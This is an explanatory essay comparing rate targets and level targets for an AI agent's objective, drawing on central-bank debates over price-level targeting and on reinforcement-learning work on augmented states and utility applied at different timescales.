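# Should an AI agent's objective compensate for its own past shortfalls?

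## What it means for an objective to count past misses

Many objectives set a target for each period, such as a warehouse's weekly quota or a central bank's annual inflation target. Whoever writes such an objective has to decide how a missed target affects the next one. Suppose an AI agent is told to deliver 10 units a week and delivers 6 in the first week. The instruction allows it to aim for 10 again in the second week, for 14 so that the two weeks total 20, or for 12 to make up half the shortfall.

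An agent that aims at 10 again has a *rate target*, which applies to each period separately, so an earlier miss does not change the current aim. An agent that aims at 14 has a *level target*, which applies to the running total, so the agent must offset an earlier miss later. The extra 4 units are *compensation*, a deliberate miss of the weekly target in the opposite direction to offset the earlier one. The agent's *accumulated shortfall* is the sum of past gaps between target and outcome, with later surpluses subtracted. It is 4 after the first week and returns to 0 after a week of 14.

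Write $x^*$ for the weekly target, $x_t$ for what the agent delivers in week $t$, and $a_t$ for what it aims at. The rules are then:

- Rate target: $a_t = x^*$.
- Level target: $a_t = x^* + S_{t-1}$, where the accumulated shortfall is $S_t = S_{t-1} + (x^* - x_t)$.
- Half carried over: $a_t = x^* + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1}$, where $h_t = a_t - x_t$ is the gap between a week's aim and its delivery.

If the agent hits every aim after the first week, four weeks run as follows.

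| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate target | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Half carried over | 6 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 38 |
| Level target | 6 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Deliveries differ only in the second week, but the totals stay different permanently. "Half the miss" is also ambiguous. In the table, the agent makes up 2 units and drops the other 2. An agent that made up half of its remaining shortfall each week would deliver 6, 12, 11 and 10.5, and its total would gradually approach the full 40. Both agents deliver 12 in the second week, so nobody could tell them apart at that point.

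The rules differ more if the agent cannot manage more than 10 a week. Its aim stays at 10 under the rate target and at 14 under the level target. If half of each shortfall carries over, the aim starts at 12, drops to 11 and then 10.5, and continues falling toward 10.

### Inflation targets and price-level targets

Central banks have debated for decades whether to make up for past misses, and most of the careful writing on the question is theirs. Banque de France's *Price-level targeting* (2018) uses the example of a central bank that wants 2% inflation, gets 1% for a year, and must then choose between aiming for 2% and 3%. Under inflation targeting, the bank ignores the miss and aims for 2% again. Under price-level targeting, it makes up the shortfall by aiming for about 3%. If prices start at 100, a 2% path takes them to 102 after one year and about 104 after two. A year of 1% inflation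 leaves them at 101, so reaching 104 the next year takes inflation of about 3%.

The rule also applies to overshoots. In an example from Hatcher and Minford, inflation jumps to 3% against a 2% target. Households and firms that understand the policy keep expecting 2% under an inflation target, but come to expect a period of 1% inflation under a price-level target. Economists call price-level targeting *history dependent* because the central bank has to offset past shocks. The target path for prices can slope upwards, so the bank can usually return to it through a period of low inflation, without prices having to fall. Cecchetti and Kim (2004), in *Inflation Targeting, Price-Path Targeting, and Output Variability*, prefer the name "price-path targeting" for this reason.

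Their paper also has the general formula behind the three rules above. Let $p_t$ be the logarithm of the price level, $p^*_t$ the bank's target for it and $\pi^*$ the desired inflation rate. Then

$$p^*_t = w\,p_{t-1} + (1-w)\,p^*_{t-1} + \pi^*.$$

The weight $w$ sets the starting point for the next step. The bank adds its 2% to the actual price level when $w = 1$, which is inflation targeting. It adds 2% to the level prices should have reached when $w = 0$, which is price-level targeting. Economists call the targets in between hybrid targets. Applied to deliveries, $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$ produces the 6, 12, 10, 10 in the table.

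Central banks have mostly chosen the rate target. Sweden targeted the price level in the 1930s, and no major central bank has done so since, though the US Federal Reserve later moved partway toward a price-level target. Clarida (2019), then the Fed's vice chair, described its existing practice in *The Federal Reserve's Review of Its Monetary Policy Strategy* as treating persistent shortfalls of inflation as "bygones", and contrasted it with "makeup" strategies, which seek to undo past misses. In 2020 the Fed adopted a makeup strategy, under which it would likely aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time after inflation had run persistently below 2%. *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (Powell, 2025) announced that the Fed had dropped the strategy.

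By October 2026 US inflation had been above the goal for close to six years. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) promised "a timely return of inflation to the 2 percent goal" but did not mention the period below 2% that a price-level targeter would have needed to work off the excess. Canada, whose central bank studied a price-level target before its 2011 policy agreement, is also keeping its 2% inflation target. Macklem (2026) defended the decision in November in *Canada's monetary policy framework*.

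What a rate target gives up is control of the total. Kahn, in *Beyond Inflation Targeting*, shows why with a bank that hits its 2% target each year except for a random error $u_t$. Inflation is the change in the (log) price level, so

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + 0.02 + u_t.$$

Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every error stays in the price level permanently. After $n$ years the price level differs from its intended path by $u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$. The errors may cancel by chance, but the policy doesn't make them cancel. If they are independent, the variance of the sum is $n$ times the variance of one error, so the typical distance from the path grows with the square root of $n$. The sum is then a random walk, and given enough time it can grow arbitrarily large.

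Under a level target, the bank aims each year at the path itself, so $p_t = p^*_t + u_t$. Only the latest error remains, so the distance from the path does not grow. If an agent's weekly deliveries miss its aim by 2 units in a typical week, its total after 100 weeks will typically be off by about 20 units under a rate target and about 2 under a level target.

In theory the drift has no limit, but it can be slow. From US data for 1995 to 2007, Kahn estimated that a price level of 100 would reach about 152 after twenty years of 2% inflation, with 95% confidence that it would lie between 147 and 157. Among countries with inflation targets, prices in Britain and the euro area had stayed remarkably close to a fixed path, though no one was trying to return them to it. Canadian prices drifted below their path for 30 quarters and then drifted back over the next 40, while Swedish prices fell steadily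 further below theirs.

In this simple model, yearly inflation under the level target equals $0.02 + u_t - u_{t-1}$. Every error enters twice, first as an accident and then, with its sign reversed, as compensation, so the variance of yearly inflation doubles. In other economic models, firms and households expect the compensation and act on that expectation, and a level target can lower losses overall. The arithmetic of drift holds for any agent with a repeated target, but the economists' case for compensation depends on how the public responds to a policy it foresees, so applying it to an AI agent requires further argument.

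### Reward, return and the augmented state

Designers of AI agents meet the same choice in reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by scoring what it does. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the situation it is in: the orders on hand, say, and which machines are running. It takes an action and receives a *reward*, which is a number. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time,

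$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the standard problem, as Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, set it out, the aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

An agent does not necessarily have a level target just because its return is a running total. Suppose the reward each week is $-(10 - x_t)^2$, a penalty that grows with the distance from 10. The first week's 6 units lose the agent 16 points. Those points stay in the sum whatever happens later, so they cannot affect which action is best in the second week, and the agent aims at 10. The same holds for an agent that maximises the number of units it delivers. Both agents act just as they would under a *forward-looking objective*, one that scores only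 present and future outcomes.

If the penalty applies to the total instead, the score after two weeks is $-(20 - x_1 - x_2)^2$. With 6 units delivered in the first week, the best second week is 14; with 10 delivered, it is 10. Past deliveries affect every later decision because the weeks are added before the penalty is applied, which would not happen if each week were scored separately and the scores then added. *AETDICE* (2026) gives the general result that when a linear scoring function is applied to accumulated rewards, the best policy does not depend on what the agent has accumulated, so the agent does not need a record of it.

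A score that depends on the past breaks an assumption of the standard method. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the key assumption is that reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's immediate state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the state shows only current requests and deliveries, two moments that look identical can call for different actions. Similarly, the delivery agent's orders and machines may look the same on the second Monday whether the first week went well or fell short. Under a level target, the agent should aim for 10 after a good week and 14 after the shortfall, and a rule based only on the present state cannot produce both.

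The remedy is to put the missing fact into the state. An *augmented state* is the situation the agent observes together with a record of the reward it has collected so far. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, write it as

$$s^A_t = (s_t,\ r^{acc}_t), \qquad r^{acc}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i r_i,$$

and show what it is worth in a task with two steps and two kinds of reward. The first step pays either 4 of one kind or 4 of the other, at random. On the second step the agent chooses which kind to receive 4 of. The score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent with the record picks whichever kind it lacks and scores 4 every time. An agent without it picks wrongly half the time, scores 0 on those occasions, and averages 2.

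For a level target, the agent needs only a running total, not the whole history. Ávila Pires and colleagues call their version of this total the agent's *stock*, and they let the designer choose its starting value. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that should deliver 40 units in four weeks could start with a stock of −40 and work towards zero. The researchers trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to set its target score, and the agent could reach various scores within a range. A designer can also cancel a past shortfall by resetting the stock, which makes the agent act as if the miss had never occurred.

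Counting past misses makes training harder. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out that once a record of the past is part of the state, experience gathered under one value of the record does not help under another, even where the environment behaves identically. A learner that treats each combination of environment state and record separately has to learn how the machines work when it is 4 units behind, and again when it is 2 units behind.

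### Learning, correcting and repaying

An agent whose objective ignores past misses can still learn from its mistakes. Suppose a conveyor jams and the agent delivers 6 units instead of 10. The agent *learns* from the miss if it revises its estimate of how often conveyors jam, *corrects the cause* if it gets the conveyor repaired, and *repays* the miss if it delivers 4 extra units. An agent with a rate target can do the learning and the repair as thoroughly as any other. An agent can also repay without doing either, by running a second shift next to the broken conveyor.

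Central banks that treat misses as bygones correct them without repaying them. In Kahn's illustration, a shock lifts inflation from 2% to 3%, and the inflation-targeting bank acts to bring it back to 2% over the next several periods. To repay the miss, the bank would have to go on to push inflation below 2%.

Making up for past misses is easy to confuse with learning from them, because an accumulated shortfall can correct for a bias the agent has not noticed. Suppose an agent is meant to deliver 10 units a week but always delivers one fewer than it aims for. Under a rate target, it delivers 9 every week. Under a level target, it delivers 9 in the first week, then adds the missing unit to its aim and delivers 10 a week from then on. It stays one unit behind, so it keeps aiming for 11. An agent that had learned about its bias could also deliver 10 a week under a rate target, by aiming for 11.

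The training procedure's memory is also easily confused with the agent's. The training procedure records what the agent did and how it scored, and uses those records to adjust the policy, but this doesn't give the finished agent a memory of its own misses. Even if training penalised every missed week heavily, an agent whose policy depends only on the present state will choose its actions each week without reference to the week before. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes algorithms that involve both kinds of record. They keep traces of rewarded and unrewarded runs for learning, use them to work out which fact about the past matters, and add that fact to the state, where the policy can act on it.

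Vamplew and Foale point out a practical consequence that earlier work had missed: an agent that acts on an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it runs. Without them, its record of past rewards becomes inaccurate. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs rewards once training is over. Continuing to supply rewards takes no extra equipment in a video game, but a robot that folds clothes may have trained with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to measure its success, and it would have to keep using them after training.

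They suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, but an estimate of the average can leave out what the agent needs to know. In their two-step task, the model would estimate 2 of each kind after the first step, a result that never occurs, and the agent would again have to guess and would score 2 on average. If the task also offers a safe route that always scores 3, an agent without the true record should take it, although an agent with the record would do better on the risky route. In the delivery example, if weeks of 6 and weeks of 14 are equally common, a model that estimates the average will give 10 every week. The agent's recorded shortfall will then always be zero, and its level target will work as a rate target.

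## The case for compensation from monetary policy

Most of the economic case for a level target comes from a model in which people don't care about the price level. They are worse off when inflation differs from its target or output differs from its natural level, but past misses do no further harm. Economists who use the model still conclude that a central bank should make up for its misses, because firms set today's prices based on what they expect the bank to do later.

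### How expected policy affects today's prices

The central bank's loss in this model is

$$E_0\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left(\pi_t^2+\lambda x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the gap between inflation and its target, and $x_t$ is the *output gap*, the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it would produce if prices adjusted freely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the output gap counts relative to inflation, and $\beta$ discounts later periods. *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003) derives this loss as an approximation to the welfare of a typical household. Because the loss squares each miss, two small misses add less to it than one large miss of the same total size.

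Firms in the model cannot change their prices whenever they like. In the usual version, which the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, each firm has a fixed chance of being able to reset its price in any period. Studies reviewed by Hatcher and Minford (2016), in *Stabilisation policy, rational expectations and price-level versus inflation targeting*, found that a price typically lasts 7 to 11 months in the United States, leaving out sales, and 10 to 13 months in the euro area. A firm that may be stuck with its price for most of a year has to consider costs and demand over that whole time. Adding up the decisions of such firms gives the price-setting equation

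$$\pi_t = \beta E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \kappa x_t + u_t.$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how strongly a boom raises inflation. The last term, $u_t$, is a *cost-push shock*, which raises inflation without a boom, for instance when wages rise for reasons unrelated to demand.

Next period's inflation obeys the same equation, so one can substitute for it, then for inflation in the period after that, and so on. Gertler (2024), in *Topic3 Graduate Macro Theory Spring 2024*, carries this through. In the notation used here, the result is

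$$\pi_t = E_t\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^i\left(\kappa x_{t+i}+u_{t+i}\right).$$

A recession that firms expect next year therefore lowers inflation this year. If $\beta$ is close to 1, the expected recession lowers inflation almost as much as a recession of the same size today. A central bank can use this to spread the output lost in fighting inflation over several periods, if firms believe its plans.

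### The best policy with and without commitment

After a cost-push shock, the central bank must either let inflation rise above its target or push output below its natural level.

Suppose that the bank decides afresh every period, which economists call *discretion*. Firms know that it will, so its announcements do not change what they expect, and the bank has to take $E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$ as given. Lowering the output gap by a small amount then lowers inflation by $\kappa$ times as much. The bank should continue until the extra loss from lower output matches the gain from lower inflation, which happens when

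$$x_t = -\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\,\pi_t.$$

This rule does not depend on the past. It targets the inflation rate, with some allowance for output. Once a one-off shock has passed, inflation and the output gap return to zero, but the price level stays where the shock left it.

Under *commitment*, the bank chooses its whole plan at the start and firms believe it. Planned inflation in any period now matters twice, because it enters the price-setting equation for that period and, as an expectation, the equation for the period before. To find the best plan, attach a multiplier $\varphi_t$ to each period's equation and minimise the expected value of

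$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left[\tfrac12\left(\pi_t^2+\lambda x_t^2\right)+\varphi_t\left(\pi_t-\kappa x_t-\beta\pi_{t+1}-u_t\right)\right].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $\pi_t$ and $x_t$ to zero gives

$$\pi_t+\varphi_t-\varphi_{t-1}=0,\qquad \lambda x_t=\kappa\varphi_t.$$

The term $\varphi_{t-1}$ brings the past into the present decision. It is zero in the first period, when there are no earlier promises to keep. Eliminating the multipliers leaves

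$$\pi_t=-\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\,(x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

Now add up these equations from the first period onward. The left side becomes the total change in the price level relative to its starting path, which we can call $p_t$. On the right, everything cancels except the latest output gap, so

$$x_t=-\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\,p_t.$$

The rule is the same as under discretion, except that $p_t$ replaces $\pi_t$. The bank holds output down as long as prices are above their old path, even after they have stopped rising, so it eventually reverses the whole increase. This is a level target, although the loss the bank minimises does not include the price level.

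A numerical example shows how much the bank gains. Let $\beta=1$, $\kappa=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.25$, so that $\kappa/\lambda=2$, and let a shock of 1 hit in period 0 only. Under discretion, firms expect no inflation in period 1, so the price-setting equation becomes $\pi=0.5(-2\pi)+1$. Inflation is therefore 0.5 and the output gap is −1. The loss is $0.5^2+0.25\times1^2=0.5$ in period 0 and zero afterwards.

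Under commitment, putting $x_t=-2p_t$ into the price-setting equation gives, for every period after the shock,

$$p_{t+1}-3p_t+p_{t-1}=0.$$

In the only solution that does not explode, $p$ shrinks each period to $(3-\sqrt5)/2\approx0.382$ of its previous value. The equation for period 0 makes the starting value 0.382 as well.

| Period | Inflation, discretion | Output gap, discretion | Inflation, commitment | Output gap, commitment | Price level, commitment |
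|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.000 | 0.382 | −0.764 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.236 | −0.292 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.034 | −0.043 | 0.021 |
| Total loss | 0.5 | | 0.382 | | |

In period 0, the committed bank has lower inflation and a milder recession, so its loss is 0.292 instead of 0.5. But its commitment also causes a further loss of 0.090 from falling prices and weak output after the shock has gone.

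The gain comes entirely from firms' expectations. In period 0 the price-setting equation is $0.382=-0.236-0.382+1$. The −0.236 is the fall in prices that firms expect in period 1, and it has the same effect as reducing the shock from 1 to 0.764. If firms did not expect the reversal, the later deflation would do harm and bring no benefit.

Even a small promise reduces the total loss. Suppose the bank promises only that prices will fall by $\varepsilon$ in period 1. Keeping the promise adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the loss in period 1, but the promise reduces the loss in period 0 by $\varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. A promise of 0.1 therefore adds 0.02 in period 1 and removes 0.095 in period 0. The best promise of this kind is 0.2, which cuts the total loss to 0.4. Spreading the reversal over later periods cuts it to 0.382.

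The argument carries over to an AI agent only if someone responds to what they expect the agent to do. The warehouse's conveyor won't run any differently this week because the agent will deliver 14 units next week, so a promise to compensate doesn't help in the week of the shortfall. But customers who know that the agent reliably makes up missed deliveries may hold smaller emergency stocks, or avoid placing duplicate orders after a bad week, and the shortfall would then do less harm. A designer who relied on this analogy would need evidence that customers respond this way.

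### Giving a level target to a bank that cannot commit

By period 1 the shock has gone, and a bank that still minimised the original loss would prefer no deflation and no output gap to carrying out its plan. Vestin (2006), in *Price-level versus inflation targeting*, showed that changing the bank's goal can make up for its inability to commit. In the standard model, a bank that decides afresh each period does better with a price-level target than with an inflation target, and if shocks do not persist, it can match the committed bank exactly.

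In the example, this means replacing $\pi_t^2$ with $p_t^2$ in the bank's loss. The bank now wants to reverse the price rise left over from period 0 in period 1, so firms are right to expect the reversal. The bank follows exactly the path in the table if its weight on the squared output gap is about 0.20, slightly below society's 0.25.

In section 1, an agent with a separate penalty for each week had no reason to repay a bad week. Vestin's result gives the designer of such an agent a reason to add the accumulated shortfall to its objective, even if the designer cares only about each week taken separately. But this reason applies only if the people who deal with the agent anticipate what it will do.

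An older argument for restricting central banks was based on the assumption that they want to push output above its natural level and so produce too much inflation on average. *The Science of Monetary Policy* (Clarida, Galí and Gertler, 1999) showed that commitment can work better than discretion even when a bank has no such aim. The bank in the example aims for an output gap of zero, but its loss under discretion is 0.118 higher than necessary.

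### Svensson's free lunch

Svensson (1996), in *Price Level Targeting vs. Inflation Targeting*, had already found an advantage in a level target, using a different model. Under some conditions, the target also makes short-run inflation steadier, with no change in how much employment varies, which Svensson called a "free lunch". The usual view was that steadying the price level in the long run makes inflation more variable in the short run.

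In Svensson's model, employment follows

$$l_t=\rho\,l_{t-1}+\alpha(\pi_t-\pi^e_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $l_t$ is (log) employment relative to its natural rate, $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation that people expected one period earlier, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock. Only surprise inflation affects employment, for example because workers and employers fix wages a period ahead. The number $\rho$ is the share of an employment gap that lasts into the next period. Employment could persist in this way if trade unions bargain only for their members and people who lose their jobs leave the union.

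The central bank dislikes both inflation gaps and employment gaps, sees each shock before it acts, and cannot commit to future policy. If it has an inflation target, it ends up following the rule $\pi_t=a-c\,l_t$, where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $l_t$ is employment, and $c>0$, so it raises inflation whenever employment is low. Much of this inflation does nothing for jobs, because people can foresee the part that follows from employment that was already low.

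If the bank has a price-level target instead, the same reasoning makes the *price level* depend on employment, with the same coefficient $c$. Inflation is then

$$\pi_t=\pi^*-c\,(l_t-l_{t-1}).$$

Under the level target, prices stay high while employment is low, but they do not keep rising. The variance of the change in employment is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of employment, so inflation varies less than under the inflation target if $\rho$ is above one half. At $\rho=0.8$ its variance is 40% as large, and with no persistence ($\rho=0$) it is twice as large, as in the arithmetic of section 1.

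A price-level target also removes the excess inflation that results when a central bank aims for more employment than the economy can sustain. Prices still settle above their target path, but the gap is constant on average, so average inflation is on target.

The result holds only if people understand the policy and form their expectations accordingly. It also requires more persistence if the bank cannot control prices exactly, because a level target doubles the variance that control errors add to inflation. Hatcher and Minford also object that the employment equation fits the data badly, since policy changes that people foresee do affect the real economy, and that the loss function isn't derived from household welfare.

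In Svensson's model, if society cares about inflation and the bank can commit, the best policy is to respond only to the current shock and let the price level drift, with no compensation for past misses. A level target is useful in that model because it restrains a bank that cannot commit and would otherwise keep reacting to past unemployment. In Vestin's model, a level target reproduces the best policy, so the two papers support level targets for different reasons.

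### Why compensation is worth most when interest rates cannot fall

Central banks usually fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them much below zero, because people can hold cash instead. To study this limit, Eggertsson and Woodford added an equation for spending:

$$x_t=E_t[x_{t+1}]-\sigma\left(i_t-E_t[\pi_{t+1}]-r^n_t\right).$$

The interest rate is $i_t$, and $i_t-E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$ is the *real* interest rate, which subtracts expected inflation. The natural rate $r^n_t$ is the real rate consistent with output at its natural level, and $\sigma$ is the sensitivity of spending to interest rates. If the natural rate falls to −2% and the bank has cut its rate to zero, only expected inflation of 2% can bring the real rate down to −2%.

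A bank with a zero inflation target cannot create that expectation, because everyone knows it will return to zero inflation as soon as it can. In the meantime people expect prices to fall, which raises the real rate and deepens the slump. Eggertsson and Woodford simulated a natural rate that drops from 4% to −2% and has a 10% chance of recovering each quarter, so it stays negative for ten quarters on average. Under the zero target, output fell 14% below its natural level and prices fell at 10% a year. A 1% inflation target reduced these figures to 7% and 4%. A 2% target prevented the slump but meant permanent 2% inflation.

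The best policy is to promise to keep interest rates low even after the economy has recovered and no longer needs them. If the natural rate of interest stays negative for fifteen quarters, the central bank should keep its rate at zero for another five. The prospect of a later boom and some inflation supports spending during the slump. A price-level target includes this promise because it requires the central bank to reverse any fall in prices.

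Eggertsson and Woodford tested a rule with a fixed target,

$$p_t+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\,x_t=p^*,$$

which is the commitment rule derived above, with $p^*$ as the starting level. They compared its expected losses after the shock with those of other policies, setting the loss under a zero inflation target at 100.

| Policy | Loss |
|---|---|
| Inflation target of 0% | 100 |
| Inflation target of 1% | 24.1 |
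| Inflation target of 2% | 32 |
| Fixed price-level target | 0.0725 |
| Best possible policy | 0.036 |

The fixed level target does so well partly because a worse shock pushes prices further below it, which leads people to expect more inflation as prices return to target. The bank doesn't need to estimate the natural rate for this to happen.

The best possible policy compensates by *more* than the full shortfall. The bank raises its price-level target while prices are below it, and prices end up slightly above their original path. Only past shortfalls justify a higher target, not expected ones. Eggertsson and Woodford warn that this last point probably depends on their simple model, in which past policy has no lasting effect on inflation or output. They also suggest that a bank might prefer a fixed price-level target because it is easier to explain and achieves most of the gain.

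One of their comparisons matters for anyone who writes objectives. Taking the change in the fixed-target rule from one period to the next gives

$$\pi_t+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}(x_t-x_{t-1})=0.$$

While interest rates are free to move, a bank that follows this version behaves exactly like one with the level target. At zero interest rates, the result is worse than under the zero inflation target, because the new rule keeps no record of how far prices have fallen below their target and calls for falling prices whenever output is growing, as it does in a recovery. Similarly, two objectives for an AI agent might lead to identical behaviour as long as the agent can hit its aims, but very different behaviour after a period when its limits prevented this, so tests in ordinary conditions would not reveal the difference.

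The table's very large gains apply only after a shock of this kind, and only if the public believes the bank. Even then, a level target doesn't rule out deflation that continues forever because everyone expects it to. Eggertsson and Woodford would prevent that with an additional promise about government debt or the money supply.

How often such shocks occur also matters. Hatcher and Minford report that Adam and Billi, using US data from a calm period, found that interest rates would hit zero in only about one quarter every 17 years under the best policy, and that the zero limit added about 1% to the losses from sticky prices. That frequency now looks optimistic, because in August 2011 the Federal Reserve expected to keep rates exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. Adam and Billi also found that the loss from being unable to commit rises by around two-thirds once the model includes the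 limit. Because the case for compensation is much stronger at zero interest rates, some economists would use a level target only after rates have reached zero.

### How well the case survives changes to the model

In a 2009 survey, Ambler concluded that a price-level target can raise welfare in *New Keynesian* models, which use the price-setting equation above. Hatcher and Minford reviewed the later research and found that this conclusion mostly held, but with more exceptions.

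They distinguish two features of the best policy: history dependence, which is robust across New Keynesian models, and a full return to the old price path, which small changes to the model can overturn.

For example, firms that cannot reset their prices might raise them automatically in line with past inflation. If they all do so in full, the best policy lets the price level drift. If they pass on only a fraction $\gamma$ of past inflation, a central bank that decides afresh each period should stabilise $p_t-\gamma p_{t-1}$. This is a level target when $\gamma=0$, an inflation target when $\gamma=1$, and a mixture otherwise. In related work by Nessén and Vestin, where some firms set prices by a backward-looking rule of thumb, the level target beat the inflation target only if these firms made up less than 68% of the total.

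Timing can also remove the benefit of compensation. Amano and colleagues assumed that the bank and the public have to act before they see the current shock. A promise of later reversal then comes too late to restrain firms' first response, and the best policy does not make up for the shock afterward. This fits the explanation above that compensation helps only by changing what people expect when the shock hits.

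In another model by Gerberding and colleagues, both finished goods and the goods used to make them have sticky prices. When productivity falls in one sector, relative prices need to change, and a central bank that forces the overall price of finished goods back to its old path does worse than one with an inflation target.

Level targets have a better record in studies where the bank follows a simple formula for interest rates. A common formula, the Taylor rule, raises rates when inflation or output is high. The level version replaces inflation with the gap between prices and their target path:

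$$i_t=c_p\,(p_t-p^*_t)+c_x x_t.$$

Hatcher and Minford found that the level version consistently did better, including in models with foreign trade, imperfect financial markets or a lower limit on interest rates. In Nakov's study, which included the limit, the extra loss compared with the best policy was 800% under the level version and 1,400% under the inflation version. Exceptions include shocks to the energy supply in a model of Canada. The level version probably does better because a basic Taylor rule does not depend on the past, and adding the price level makes it do so, as the best policies do.

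These results support an objective that takes the past into account, but they give much weaker support to one that makes up for every miss in full.

The gains are also modest in ordinary times. Many of the studies that favour a level target estimate that its benefit is equivalent to a permanent rise in consumption of less than 0.1%. Coibion and colleagues found a benefit of about 0.5% when they accounted for the lower limit on interest rates. A central bank with a level target hits that limit less often, so it can aim for lower inflation on average.

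Nearly all of this research assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that people understand the policy and forecast accordingly. Hatcher and Minford cite two 1990s studies in which people formed expectations only from past inflation, and a level target made both inflation and output more variable.

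## The case for compensation when the total is what matters

In the monetary models, compensation helps because firms expect it. A second argument for compensation doesn't depend on expectations. Suppose a customer is building a machine that needs 40 units and won't run with fewer. If the agent delivers 6 units in the first of four weeks, the customer needs 34 in the other three, whether or not anybody foresaw the extra deliveries. The argument applies when the value of the work depends on the total but isn't proportional to it.

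### Utility per step, per episode and across episodes

A *utility function* $u$ measures how much a reward is worth to someone. Designers can apply it to the reward at each step, to the total over an *episode* (one complete run of a task, such as a four-week order), or to the average total over many episodes. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, define the three objectives as follows, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$:

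- Per step: $E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u(R_t)\right]$
- Per episode: $E\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right)\right]$
- Across episodes: $u\left(E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]\right)$

In a car crash, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, and many light bumps don't cause the same harm as one hard collision, so utility should be applied to each step. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and cares how that course turns out. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use and delay.

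The choice makes no difference if utility is linear. With $u(r) = w \cdot r$, the weight $w$ moves freely through sums and averages:

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot R_t\right] = E\left[w\cdot\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] = w\cdot E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right].$$

With a non-linear utility, the three objectives can favour different behaviour. In a two-week task, for example, the first week's delivery is either 6 or 14, with equal probability, and the agent controls the second week's delivery exactly. Utility is minus the squared distance from the target, which is 10 for a single week and 20 for both weeks together. One agent always delivers 10 in the second week. Another compensates, delivering 14 after a week of 6 and 6 after a week of 14.

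| Where the utility applies | Always delivers 10 | Compensates |
|---|---|---|
| Each week | −16 | −32 |
| Each two-week total | −16 | 0 |
| Average total over many episodes | 0 | 0 |

Compensation is justified only if there is a reason to care about each two-week total, such as a customer who receives only one order. Making up a first-week shortfall in the second week then brings the total back to its target. If each week counts separately, overshooting in the second week is just another miss. If only the average total matters, good and bad two-week periods already cancel out, so compensating gains nothing.

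A target for the total also leaves the timing open. After a first week of 6, deliveries of 14, 10 and 10 reach 40, and so do 10, 10 and 14. A designer who wants to avoid uneven weeks has to specify that separately. Mertens and colleagues suspect that many important problems have utility at several levels, and that existing methods handle only one at a time. In radiotherapy, for example, doctors spread the radiation over several sessions to limit damage to nearby organs, but the total dose has to be high enough to kill the tumour. Exposure to toxic substances can also do harm both immediately and over months.

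Caring about both levels changes how much compensation is best. Suppose the warehouse adds up the squared misses of each week and the squared miss of the total. If the agent delivers $d$ extra units in each of the three remaining weeks, its further loss is

$$3d^2 + (4-3d)^2,$$

which is smallest at $d=1$. The agent makes up 3 of the 4 missing units and drops the last one. With a heavier weight on the total, $d$ approaches $\tfrac43$ and the agent makes up nearly everything.

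### When the best action depends on past rewards

A non-linear utility for the total does not always make the past relevant. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite an earlier result for tasks of fixed length without discounting: dynamic programming, the standard way to compute a best policy, can do without a record of past rewards if the utility is linear, apart from an added constant, or exponential. The exponential case is easy to check. If the agent has collected $c$ and will collect $G$ more, then

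$$e^{\lambda(c+G)} = e^{\lambda c}\,e^{\lambda G}.$$

The past multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, so it cannot change which option is best. An agent with this kind of utility could lose a lot from a bad first week and still have no reason to act differently in the second.

Vamplew and Foale describe cases in which the agent can already tell from its situation what reward it has collected. This can happen when nothing in the environment is random, or when the agent receives all its reward on the last step.

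Outside these cases, a record of past rewards can help an agent a lot. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step task from section 1, where the score is the smaller of two reward totals, such a record raises the average score from 2 to 4. The two possible rewards are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, with one number for each kind of reward.

Without a record, the agent can only choose $(4,0)$ on the second step with some fixed probability $p$. It ends with $(4,4)$ with probability $1-p$ if the first step paid $(4,0)$, and with probability $p$ if the first step paid $(0,4)$. Otherwise it scores 0. Its average score is

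$$\tfrac12\cdot 4(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot 4p = 2,$$

so no choice of $p$ helps.

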